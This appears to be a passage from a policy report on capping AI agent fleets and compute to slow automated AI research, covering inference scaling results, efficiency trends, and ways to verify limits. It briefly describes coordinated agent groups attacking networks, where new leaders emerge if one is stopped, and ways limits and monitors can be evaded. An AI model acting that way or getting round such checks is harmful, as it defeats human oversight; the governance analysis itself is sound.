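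Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* is more confident that a growing number of AI researchers would more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. It estimates that AI software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which would allow progress to accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. But it names fixed computing power as a major obstacle, because it limits how many experiments can run in parallel. If the estimate is right, a limit that keeps total computation constant could still allow dramatic progress within months.

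### What more computation per task adds

The evidence is stronger for another use of computation, letting an agent work on a task for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. They gave up to 12 models far more tokens than such tests usually allow. The software summarised histories longer than 130,000 tokens. In five of the seven sets of tasks, the models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, with or without being told whether an answer was correct. The data for the two cybersecurity sets came from earlier runs under a similar procedure.

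AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds figures for several of the gains.

| Test | What the agents do | Tasks | Most tokens per attempt | Effect of more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work through a command line | 86 | 10 million | Still improving at ten times the usual budget |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repair and extend real software | 100 | 30 million | With TerminalBench, about 25 percent better at 10 million than at 1 million |
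| FrontierMath | Solve expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million | Improved well beyond the usual 1 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million | About 22 percent better, with a usual budget of 64,000 |
| HealthBench | Respond to medical questions | 100 | 10 million | No further gain beyond the usual budget |
| Short cybersecurity tasks | Find hidden text by breaking into test systems | 71 | 50 million | About 8 percent of tasks solved only with 10 million or more |
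| The Last Ones | Carry out a 32-step attack on a test network | 1 | 100 million | No model finished with less than 30 million |

Extra tokens helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. This explains why HealthBench is the exception. AI research probably benefits too, because an agent can measure whether its code runs faster. But research ideas often take an expensive experiment to check, and no one tells the agent whether its answer was correct. In the AISI tests, telling agents whether they were correct helped most on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. The results for FrontierMath and The Last Ones are also less certain because each has few tasks.

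AI models can complete much longer tasks with a larger token budget. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If the relationship between those two points is smooth, halving the larger budget would reduce the estimate to about 9 hours.

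AISI also finds that the number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take to do it, with a fitted exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. It gives the examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. Those round figures rise more steeply than the fitted exponent implies, since an exponent of 1.0 or less would give an hour-long task at most 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task. On either estimate, longer tasks need much more computation.

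A limit on the number of agents would barely restrict this source of capability. If input tokens count each time the agent sends them, an agent with the median history in the coding traces would use 50 million tokens in about 420 requests. At the reference fleet's pace, one agent would make those requests in less than six hours. A company with five agents could still give each of them the largest budget that AISI used for the short cybersecurity tasks.

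A limit on total computation restricts how many such tasks the company can run, but the company can keep its hardest research going by dropping easier work. To limit the difficulty of the tasks directly, a regulator would have to cap the tokens spent on each one. The company could then divide a long project into several tasks and pass notes between them, so the regulator would again have to define what counts as a single task.

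McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Separate attempts worked best on medical and expert questions, which need no lasting changes to files or programs, and worst on tasks such as programming, where each action changes what the agent has to do next. This supports giving more weight to serial work in AI research. But the separate attempts never communicated, so the comparison is weaker evidence about agents that share their findings.

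Better models can matter more than more agents or more tokens. In an earlier AISI study of attacks on test networks, increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. Newer models produced a larger gain. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6, released 18 months later. For pacing, the computation used to develop the next model is therefore a better target than the computation agents use on any one task.

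A company can partly replace computation used to train a model with computation used to run it, called inference. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training computation by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference computation to compensate. The gains from running a model for longer eventually level off, and models with more training score higher at every level of inference computation. A company therefore can't fully offset a limit on training with more inference, but it could recover part of the loss unless the limit also covered inference.

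### Whether agents will coordinate better

The low estimates of λ come from agents that may have been bad at working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate written instructions, and predicted that this wouldn't last. Brown has since said that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which had learned to think alone, were distracted by messages from other agents. Training with other agents now seems to have overcome this.

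The management professor Ethan Mollick had expected that people would need to design organisations of agents much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, published on One Useful Thing, he says he was wrong, because organising work is another skill that AI can learn. His evidence is mostly experience with recent products, but it fits what Brown describes.

Agents could also become more useful to one another by being less alike. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on formal models and research on human groups to argue that deep breakthroughs will come from groups of agents that think differently. Trammell agrees that similarity is a severe weakness of today's agents. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If so, a company under a limit on agents could gain more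 by training a few different kinds of agent than it lost by running fewer of them.

Better coordination would make a limit on numbers more important. With λ = 0.5, a fleet that grows from 1,000 agents to 100,000 does ten times as much research, but with λ = 0.9 it does 63 times as much. Halving the fleet would cut the company's output by 46 percent instead of 29 percent. But doubling the speed would still more than make up for that loss, so the regulator would have to limit speed as well.

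Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research a hundred times faster soon, though he doesn't rule out a factor of three. With λ = 0.5, tripling the speed would take nine times as many agents if nothing else held them back.

### Slowing research and preventing group attacks

The case for counting agents is stronger if the aim is to prevent harm by coordinated groups. A second agent that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing to research, but a second agent in an attack can take over if someone stops the first. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* points out that the group in the Hugging Face incident had several leaders, who emerged largely because of the information they happened to find and share. If any of hundreds of agents can take the lead, stopping one may not stop the group. Running a single agent faster doesn't provide this redundancy.

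Some attacks also divide more easily than research does. Breaking into a hundred unrelated companies is close to a hundred separate tasks, so λ may be near 1. Defenders have to respond within hours or days, and the Opus 5.5 results suggest that large groups have their greatest advantage over such short periods. A group of 10 that needs a week to do what 100 agents do in an afternoon gives defenders far more time to notice the attack.

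But faster agents reduce that time too, and a single agent can be dangerous with enough computation. The models that completed AISI's 32-step network attack did so alone. A limit on how many agents can reach one another might therefore prevent attacks that need many participants but still allow a company to run one very capable agent with a budget of 100 million tokens.

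## How fast engineering improvements weaken a fixed limit

Most of the comparisons so far look at the reference fleet just before and just after a limit takes effect. But a limit meant to slow research has to last for months or years. During that time, developers will find ways to do the same work with less computation, and chip makers will sell faster chips, so a fixed limit will restrict the fleet's work less and less.

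Suppose efficiency grows g-fold a year. A piece of work that takes one unit of computation today will take 1/g^t units after t years. A fleet with half its old computation can do all its old work again once g^t = 2, which happens after

t = ln 2 / ln g years

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 7.6 months if g is 3, 4.6 months if it is 6, 3 months if it is 16 and 2 months if it is 60. All four rates come from published estimates, so nobody can say how long such a limit would last to within a factor of nearly four. A harsher cut lasts longer, but not in proportion to its size. Cutting the fleet to a tenth instead of a half makes the limit last 3.3 times as long.

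### What the estimates measure

Most estimates concern training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is roughly a threefold reduction a year, and it covers only pre-training. A later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

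The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They compared Llama models of different sizes within each of three generations to estimate how much capability extra computation adds by itself, and credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. But the estimated yearly gain from better methods was about 4-fold, 5-fold or 20-fold depending on the generation, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean that methods are not improving and the limit never weakens, to 50.

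MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures. Its author, Scher, measured how quickly the smallest amount of training computation used to reach each of several capability levels fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In the comments on the full post, a critic called the method unreliable because of this spread and suspected that two inefficient models had driven the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic then withdrew the second objection and agreed that the true rate was well above 3-fold a year. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

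Scher calls this "catch-up" because it tracks how much computation developers need to reproduce an existing capability. This measure suits a company that only wants to continue its existing work under a new limit. But developers often catch up by distillation, and the estimates leave out the computation used to train the teacher model. If the company trains the teacher after a limit on total computation takes effect, that training counts toward the limit.

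Some evidence points to slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the reference fleet could perform in about 21 minutes, and they think many improvements help only at larger scale. Epoch AI's author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, guesses that the gain across all stages of training is about 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, but says this guess might change from day to day.

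### Why cheaper training doesn't mean cheaper agents

The fleet's agents run an already trained model, so the computation needed to run it matters most. Training computation grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data, while the computation for each token the model later generates depends mainly on its size. A developer who needs a third as much data for a model of the same size cuts training computation to a third, but the agents need as much computation as before. If the developer instead shrinks the model and the data by the same factor to get the same threefold reduction, the model becomes only about 1.7 times smaller (the square root of 3). Halving the computation needed to run the agents would then take 15 months instead of 7.6.

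Epoch AI reports what it considers weak evidence that more of the savings came from using less data than from using smaller models. Reasoning models complicate this further, because they reach a given score with less training by writing much more text for each answer. Training estimates also miss improvements in serving. Patel and Han note that their figures leave out a change in Llama 3 that reduced the size of stored histories.

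Prices are a more direct measure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given test score fell between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Part of the fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove those effects, they looked only at openly available models and divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls efficiency in running models the ideal measure and uses their figure for graduate-level science questions, 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. On that estimate, efficiency gains would cancel out a halving of the allowance in about 7 months, with a range of 4 to 19 months.

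According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the 3-fold figures for training and for running models measure different things, and the saving in running models comes mostly from distillation, so their agreement shouldn't be taken as confirmation of both. The price-based figure also includes savings that don't reduce the number of operations, such as fuller batches, so a limit in FLOP may last somewhat longer than 7 months.

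Raw prices would be a poor guide for a regulator. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. These are prices per token, and an agent may need more tokens to finish a task than it used to. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to track the price per completed task and couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. Two-thirds of its observations combined an earlier price with a token count from summer 2026.

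Chips improve more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a gain of about 1.3-fold a year in operations per dollar. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a doubling every two years, plus a further gain of up to tenfold in total from chips that use less precise numbers.

| What improves | Gain per year | Time until half is enough | Source |
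|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale pre-training | 1.57-fold | 18 months | Patel and Han |
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| Training to a given capability | 6-fold | 4.6 months | Ho and colleagues, 2025 |
| All stages of training (a guess) | 10-fold | 3.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Catch-up in training | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | MIRI |
| Running a model, from prices | 3.2-fold | 7 months | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
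| Operations per dollar of chips | 1.3-fold | 32 months | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |

The limit still has an effect after the fleet gets back to its old output, because without it the company would also have been adding chips. If its computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, and its efficiency 3-fold, it would have done about ten times as much work after a year. With its computation fixed at half its starting level, it does only 1.5 times as much.

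A company can also use the savings to train a better model instead of doing the same work with less computation, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that leading models gained 0.55 points a year on their capability scale, and that better methods alone would have given about 0.3 points (range 0.1 to 0.5) with training computation held constant. A fixed cap on training computation would therefore have slowed progress by a little under half, though the uncertainty is large. So a fixed limit can keep slowing development for years, but it can't hold a fleet's work or a model's capability below a set level for long.

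### How quickly each limit weakens

A company can get around a limit on registered agents without any engineering progress, by running two threads under each registration from the first day. Lowering the limit later doesn't help, because the company can run four threads per registration as easily as two. If the regulator counts working histories instead, the limit weakens only when serving gets faster or models become more capable.

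A limit on simultaneous requests weakens as serving gets faster. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much serving speed improves each year, and advertised speeds are hard to turn into one because they come from different models and hardware. But a limit that halves the number of simultaneous requests stops working once speed doubles, and Anthropic and OpenAI already sell larger speedups. How long the limit lasts depends mainly on how soon a company can get enough suitable chips.

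Better methods weaken every limit on computation, but faster chips weaken a limit in GPU-hours and not one in FLOP. If methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.3-fold, the combined gain is 3.9-fold a year. Engineering improvements would then cancel the effect of halving a GPU-hour limit in about 6 months, compared with 7.6 months for a FLOP limit.

That is probably too optimistic for fleets of agents. The 1.3-fold figure is a gain per dollar, but a limit in GPU-hours counts an expensive chip the same as a cheap one. By Li's index, each unit of arithmetic capacity could support 1.8 times as many agents after one year. At that rate, even a halved allowance in H100-equivalents would last less than 5 months.

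### Whether a limit slows these gains or speeds them up

All these calculations assume that a limit doesn't change the rate of improvement, but opponents of caps on computation often argue that a cap would increase it. While computation is growing fast, researchers look for ways to benefit from twice as much of it and may neglect methods that get more from the same amount. A cap would give them a reason to look for those methods. Some of these methods would also work at larger scale, so a company could come out of a slowdown with better methods than it would otherwise have had.

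If companies kept buying chips during a cap on the size of training runs, they could start much larger runs as soon as the cap ended. This potential for a sudden jump is called an overhang. Several years of progress could then happen in a short time, perhaps just when models were becoming most dangerous and people most needed time to study them.

The hardware argument matters only if the limit ends suddenly or companies find a way around it. Even then, they might not catch up completely, because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. A government could also raise the limit in steps instead of ending it suddenly. The argument about methods is harder to dismiss, because more efficient methods weaken the limit while it is still in force. But it depends on companies having left large savings unexplored, which seems doubtful when computation is already one of their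 largest costs.

Critics also reply that efficiency research depends on plentiful computation. A commenter in the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past improvements came from trial and error that researchers could afford only because computation had become cheaper. In this view, shortages push people towards small adjustments of no lasting value.

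*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) provides some experimental support. Earlier estimates implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the paper's experiments on small models found a combined saving of less than tenfold from many of the known improvements. The paper attributes most of the gap to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

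If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale. According to Epoch AI (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and a fixed cap would stop that growth. A cap would also make such ideas harder to find, because they show little benefit in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. However, they extrapolated from small experiments to training runs more than ten thousand times larger.

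Patel and Han's results give a reason to doubt that the slowdown would be so large. In their experiments, better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold over six years, and better models only 3.7-fold. They report Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many data improvements simply by testing them, which could be done with small models. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving during a recent year when training computation barely grew, and considers better data the likelier explanation.

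A cap on total computation would probably slow efficiency gains somewhat, because experiments and the agent fleet would share the same allowance. It is unlikely to stop them, since Barnett found that about half of the past improvements he studied would have fitted under very strict caps. Limits on agents or requests do not slow gains in this way, because they let the company run as many experiments on faster serving as its chips allow. They also give it an extra reason to run those experiments.

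### Lowering the limit

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett argues that governments must lower a threshold on training computation once developers can train dangerous models below it. To keep the reference fleet's work constant, a regulator would have to lower its allowance as fast as efficiency rises:

allowance after t years = first allowance / g^t

The simplest way to do this is to write a schedule into the law. If g is 3, the allowance falls by about 9 percent a month. Inspectors would only have to measure computation, and companies could plan ahead. But legislators would have to choose g in advance. If they chose 3 and the true rate was 6, the work the fleet could do would double every year. If the true rate was 1.57, it would fall by almost half every year.

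Companies would want a low assumed rate of improvement, and could find respectable research to support one. They could also train a more efficient model before the schedule began, which would make the first few reductions easier to meet.

A limit that keeps falling eventually reaches a size that inspectors can't find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a 3-fold yearly gain, at which a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 takes only about 1,000 two years later. If that rate continued, the training run would fit on 16 H100s a little under six years after 2022. MIRI's draft agreement requires registration at that size. At a 16-fold yearly gain, it would take just over two years. This is why Barnett expects that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require restrictions on research.

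A regulator could avoid guessing the rate by tying the allowance to measured progress. For example, an outside laboratory could measure every three months how much computation the best available model needs to complete a fixed set of tasks. If the tasks took 30 percent less computation than before, every company's allowance would fall by 30 percent.

The measured rate of improvement would depend largely on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that improvements in methods look small when the target is easy and account for almost all of the progress when it is hard. The starting point also matters. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

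Measurement also takes time. Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. It usually could within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations where the speed hadn't changed. With real data, the method measured a 1.95-fold speed-up in spring 2024, just short of their 2-fold threshold, so an automatic rule set at that threshold would not have been triggered. If efficiency grows 16-fold a year, a company can make up for a halved allowance in three months, which is as long as detection can take.

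Under this rule, companies would gain from making their models appear inefficient in tests. A company could keep its most efficient model for internal use, or train it to write unnecessarily long answers to the reference tasks. The laboratory could test only public models, which companies have reason to keep efficient because customers would not buy wasteful ones, but it would then miss the internal models, which matter most for pacing.

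A rule that lowers allowances as efficiency improves could track either each company's efficiency or the industry's. If it tracked each company's, a company that halved its computation per task would lose half its allowance and gain nothing. That would discourage efficiency research and reward companies for hiding their results. If it tracked the industry's, a company would still profit by improving faster than its rivals, and slower companies would have to cut their work.

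The third option is to have an agency review the limit at fixed intervals. Reviewers could account for changes that a formula would miss, such as faster serving or a new way of dividing work between agents. But the limit weakens between reviews. With a review every three months, the work it allows grows by about 30 percent in each interval if g is 3, and doubles if g is 16. With a yearly review, it grows 3-fold or 16-fold. A company could also wait until just after a review to introduce a more efficient model, and use it until the next review.

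The agency would depend heavily on the company for its evidence, so the rule should specify what happens if a review is late or reaches no conclusion. If the old limit stays in force, the company gains from every delay. But if the allowance keeps falling on a schedule until the agency decides otherwise, a company that thinks the schedule is too strict has to provide measurements that show this.

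## What each limit requires an inspector to measure, and whether limits can be combined

An agency can check compliance with a limit on computation partly by counting chips. If inspectors count 26 H100s in a building and make sure that no more arrive, the company can't use more than 624 GPU-hours a day there, whatever its logs contain. That is half of what the 52-chip reference fleet used in the earlier example. Agents and requests have no comparably firm ceiling, so inspectors have to count them from records produced by software the company writes.

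### The records behind each unit

| Unit | Record that would show compliance | Who normally holds it | What an outsider could check independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | Register of identifiers | The company or a registry | Whether an action carries a valid identifier, but not how many lines of work share it |
| Working histories | Transcripts, and logs of the software that runs the agents | The company | Almost nothing |
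| Simultaneous requests | Gateway and server logs | The company, or a provider that runs the model for it | A loose ceiling, from the memory of the chips |
| Tokens written | Server logs | The same | A loose ceiling, from network traffic |
| GPU-hours | Log of jobs and the chips they used | The company or its cloud provider | The number of chips, and whether they draw power |
| FLOP | Counters on the chips, or estimates from logs | The company | A ceiling, from the number and speed of the chips |

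The ceiling on requests is loose because chips can hold many histories at once. If each history takes 2 gigabytes, 26 H100s split into two groups can hold two copies of the reference fleet's model and about 840 histories, more than twice a limit of 400.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector has to establish both that the work a company declares happened as described and that the company did no other work. A log helps only with the first, because a list of 500 agents can be accurate and still leave out another 500. To find undeclared work, the inspector has to compare the total computation declared with what the chips could have done, so even a limit on agents or requests requires information about computation.

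That comparison is difficult for agents. Running at full speed, 26 H100s could do about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, but half of the reference fleet's work accounts for only 3.5 × 10²⁰. The inspector would need good reason to believe the chips spent the rest of the time waiting for memory rather than doing undeclared work. Nobody can yet say reliably how fully a given workload should use a given set of chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

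### Chips that count operations

A counter on each chip would replace the company's estimate of FLOP with a measurement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND analysis noting that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and data sent between chips. A manufacturer could add logic that stops the chip when it reaches a licensed maximum. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include such caps in their plan for halting large training runs, though they acknowledge that some mechanisms that require hardware changes aren't ready for use.

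The difficulty is making a counter that its owner can't alter. One design places a second, secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. It monitors the instructions and data that pass through, and can avoid counting the same operation twice when many chips work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version for existing chips would take less than two years to design and test. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of hardware-based monitoring as low, which on its scale means that there are no working prototypes.

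A trustworthy counter would settle some of the earlier disputes about FLOP, such as how much extra arithmetic speculative decoding uses, but it would not show what the operations were for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its data center for inference when the whole site is actually training one model. The total would still be correct, so it would not expose the false claim.

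### Limits on the traffic between chips

Groups of chips exchange much more data during training than during inference. Groups that train a model together repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model itself. During inference, a group that holds the whole model needs to receive and send only text.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates the bandwidth that Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, needs to and from each pod, a group of 128 H100s. Ordinary training needs about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. Inference needs at most 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less. Newer methods of distributed training might reduce training's requirement 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow that training about a hundredfold and leave enough bandwidth for text inference.

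The report rates this approach as highly feasible within two years, because inspectors could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. But loading the model onto a pod at 125 kilobytes a second would take about 75 days, so the operator would need occasional periods of faster transfer. Images and video might also exceed the limit.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* builds on this idea. Lucid sells verification technology, and it has not built the design or had anyone try to defeat it. Each pod would have 72 newer chips and a connection limited to 125 megabytes a second. A router would send every request to a random pod, making it hard for pods to pass intermediate results to one another. Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's largest would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. An AI model generated the analysis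 behind this estimate, and the multiple could fall to about 25 if the company could choose which pods connect to which router.

There is no known outside review of Lucid's design, but it can be partly checked against the older MIRI estimate. Lucid's limit per pod is a thousand times looser than MIRI's, partly because it leaves room for images. Distributed training of a model the size of Llama 3.1 would use less than a ninth of that limit. Random routing would probably not prevent such training, because one pod could hold the whole model and every pod would need the same update. Lucid acknowledges that its design doesn't cover models that fit in one pod, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning within a pod.

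Random routing would also increase the computation needed to run agents. A request would rarely reach the pod that had stored its history, so the server would have to process the history again. With requests like those in the coding traces, it would process about 18 times as many tokens. Lucid says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research.

A traffic meter could in principle enforce a limit on tokens. At 17 bits per token, the reference fleet's 40,000 tokens a second come to 85 kilobytes a second. But software can probably compress text to less than one bit per token, so a connection sized for the fleet's present output could carry at least 17 times as many tokens.

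*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides can examine it later. The recording would give an inspector more evidence than a speed limit would, but the device exists only as a schematic design.

### Power draw and repeated calculations

An inspector can also measure electricity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a classifier used the power draw of a single H200 chip to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart, with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. A detector prepared for such attempts caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training in three of the four cases. They don't claim this is a full test against a determined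 operator, and a data center has thousands of chips rather than one.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that the chips already produce, so it needs no new equipment. Its tests include 59 disguised training workloads. The operator could falsify the readings, a problem that a meter outside the chip avoids.

These classifiers detect training, but the reference fleet only does inference. Even a perfect classifier would therefore give the same correct result, no training, whether the fleet had 500 agents or 5,000.

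An inspector can get more specific evidence by repeating some of the calculations. The company records its requests and outputs, and the inspector reruns a random sample on trusted chips. Small rounding differences used to make exact comparison difficult, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that outputs on Nvidia chips can match to the last bit if the company avoids one class of operations and records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software and how it divided the model among chips.

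With most current software, the record must also include the batch size, because it affects rounding. That could help enforce a limit on simultaneous requests, since repeating the calculations with a false batch size might produce outputs that don't match the recorded ones. This check wouldn't work if the company adopted software whose results don't depend on batch size, as DeepSeek has for its V4 model. Repeating calculations also requires chips that the company trusts with its weights, and can't reveal requests missing from the record.

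### What a company can enforce on itself

A company that limits its own agents can use any unit, because it controls the logs, the servers and the software that starts agents. It has to make sure that neither the agents nor the teams in charge of them can change the count.

*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes a working example called Scientist World, in which AI agents turned 1,000 published AI papers into environments where other agents could try to improve on the results. The agents had to run experiments but couldn't start them directly, so an agent ended its turn by writing a short file that requested a job. Separate software checked the request against three limits: the GPU-hours left in the project's budget, how much computing the project could use at once, and how long one job could run. It then refused the request or passed it to the shared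 chips.

Each limit prevents a problem that the others don't. Without a limit on total computation, a small project could run forever. Without a limit on simultaneous use, one project could take the whole pool and make the others wait. Without a time limit, a stalled job would keep its chips. The software also woke the agent at intervals to check a long job's logs, so it could cancel an experiment that was clearly failing.

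The system shows that software can apply several limits at once to agents that work without people, across almost 240,000 jobs. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the limits are tight. Each project could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but the median project used 0.4, and all 1,000 together used 2,286, which is less than the reference fleet provides in two days. The GPU-hour budget also covered only the experiments, not the computation behind the 51 billion tokens the agents read and the 231 million they wrote while building the environments. A company using this system for pacing would have to count that computation too.

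### What a national regulator can check

A regulator with access to logs and staff can use most of the same units if it can compare records from different sources. Suppose a company reports 400 simultaneous requests of 40 seconds each. By Little's law, about 10 requests should start every second. If the logs of the software that runs the agents show 20 starting every second, either the requests are shorter than reported or about 800 are in progress. To hide a false report, the company would have to alter both sets of logs consistently, and probably the record of GPU-hours too.

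This also makes the audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose more useful, since the auditor could check a claim about purpose against the agents' transcripts. Employees can report what the logs leave out. An engineer would know, for example, if two lines of work shared one registration. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, though their effect depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Barnett and colleagues also rate the readiness of whistleblowing as high, but they rate auditors placed inside companies as medium and software monitoring as low, because software is easier to subvert.

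Subversion is less of a threat to a regulator that can question engineers and impose penalties, because the company has to keep operating in the country and many employees would have to take part in a large deception. The bigger risk, as the earlier comparisons showed, is that the company reports truthfully but reorganises its work to get around the definition.

### What rival states can check

Two governments that don't trust each other can't rely on logs or on employees' freedom to speak. Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to verify an agreement between them. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that a state could probably get around the technical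 methods until much more research and testing is done. Barnett and colleagues give monitoring at data centers their highest grade for readiness. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' view, because the grade means only that no technological hurdle prevents the introduction of monitoring.

| Unit | Company limiting itself | National regulator | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | Usable | Useful for tracing responsibility, weak as a limit | Not usable |
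| Working histories | Usable | Usable with access to transcripts and agent software | Not usable |
| Simultaneous requests | Usable | Usable with server logs | Only with a device that both sides trust to count them |
| GPU-hours | Usable | Usable | Usable as a count of chips |
| FLOP | Usable | Usable as an estimate from logs | A ceiling only, until trusted counters exist |

Even counting chips works best for large projects. Baker and colleagues consider operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At the reference fleet's pace, 30,000 agents would need only about 1,600 chips. MIRI's proposed registration threshold of 16 H100s would cover smaller sites, but inspectors would have to find many more sites.

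Tracking computation is likely to become harder. Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes how governments could lose track of it. Smugglers move chips without records, states might stockpile chips before an agreement, and some chips will be at military sites that no government wants to open to inspectors. Distributed training and more efficient methods would also make smaller hidden sites useful, and Barnett considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse.

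He also argues that inference is much harder to restrain than training. A model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a government can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. This partly explains why his plan, like the MIRI draft it builds on, concentrates on training. A limit on agents applies to inference, so rivals would find it harder to verify than a limit on training.

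Barnett points to the START treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If states did not trust any monitoring method enough, they could switch their chips off. Rivals could easily verify this, but it would end every harmless use of those chips.

### Two limits on the reference fleet

A regulator that can measure several units could limit more than one. The table shows the reference fleet under a limit of 400 simultaneous requests, under a limit on GPU-hours, and under both. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier batch example, with groups of 13 H100s.

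| Limits | Groups of chips | Requests per group | Tokens per second per request | Total tokens per second | Share of original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 200 | 50 | 40,000 | 100% |
| 400 requests | 8 | 50 | 100 | 40,000 | 100% |
| 400 requests, 1,248 GPU-hours a day | 4 | 100 | 75 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 624 GPU-hours a day | 2 | 400 | 30 | 24,000 | 60% |
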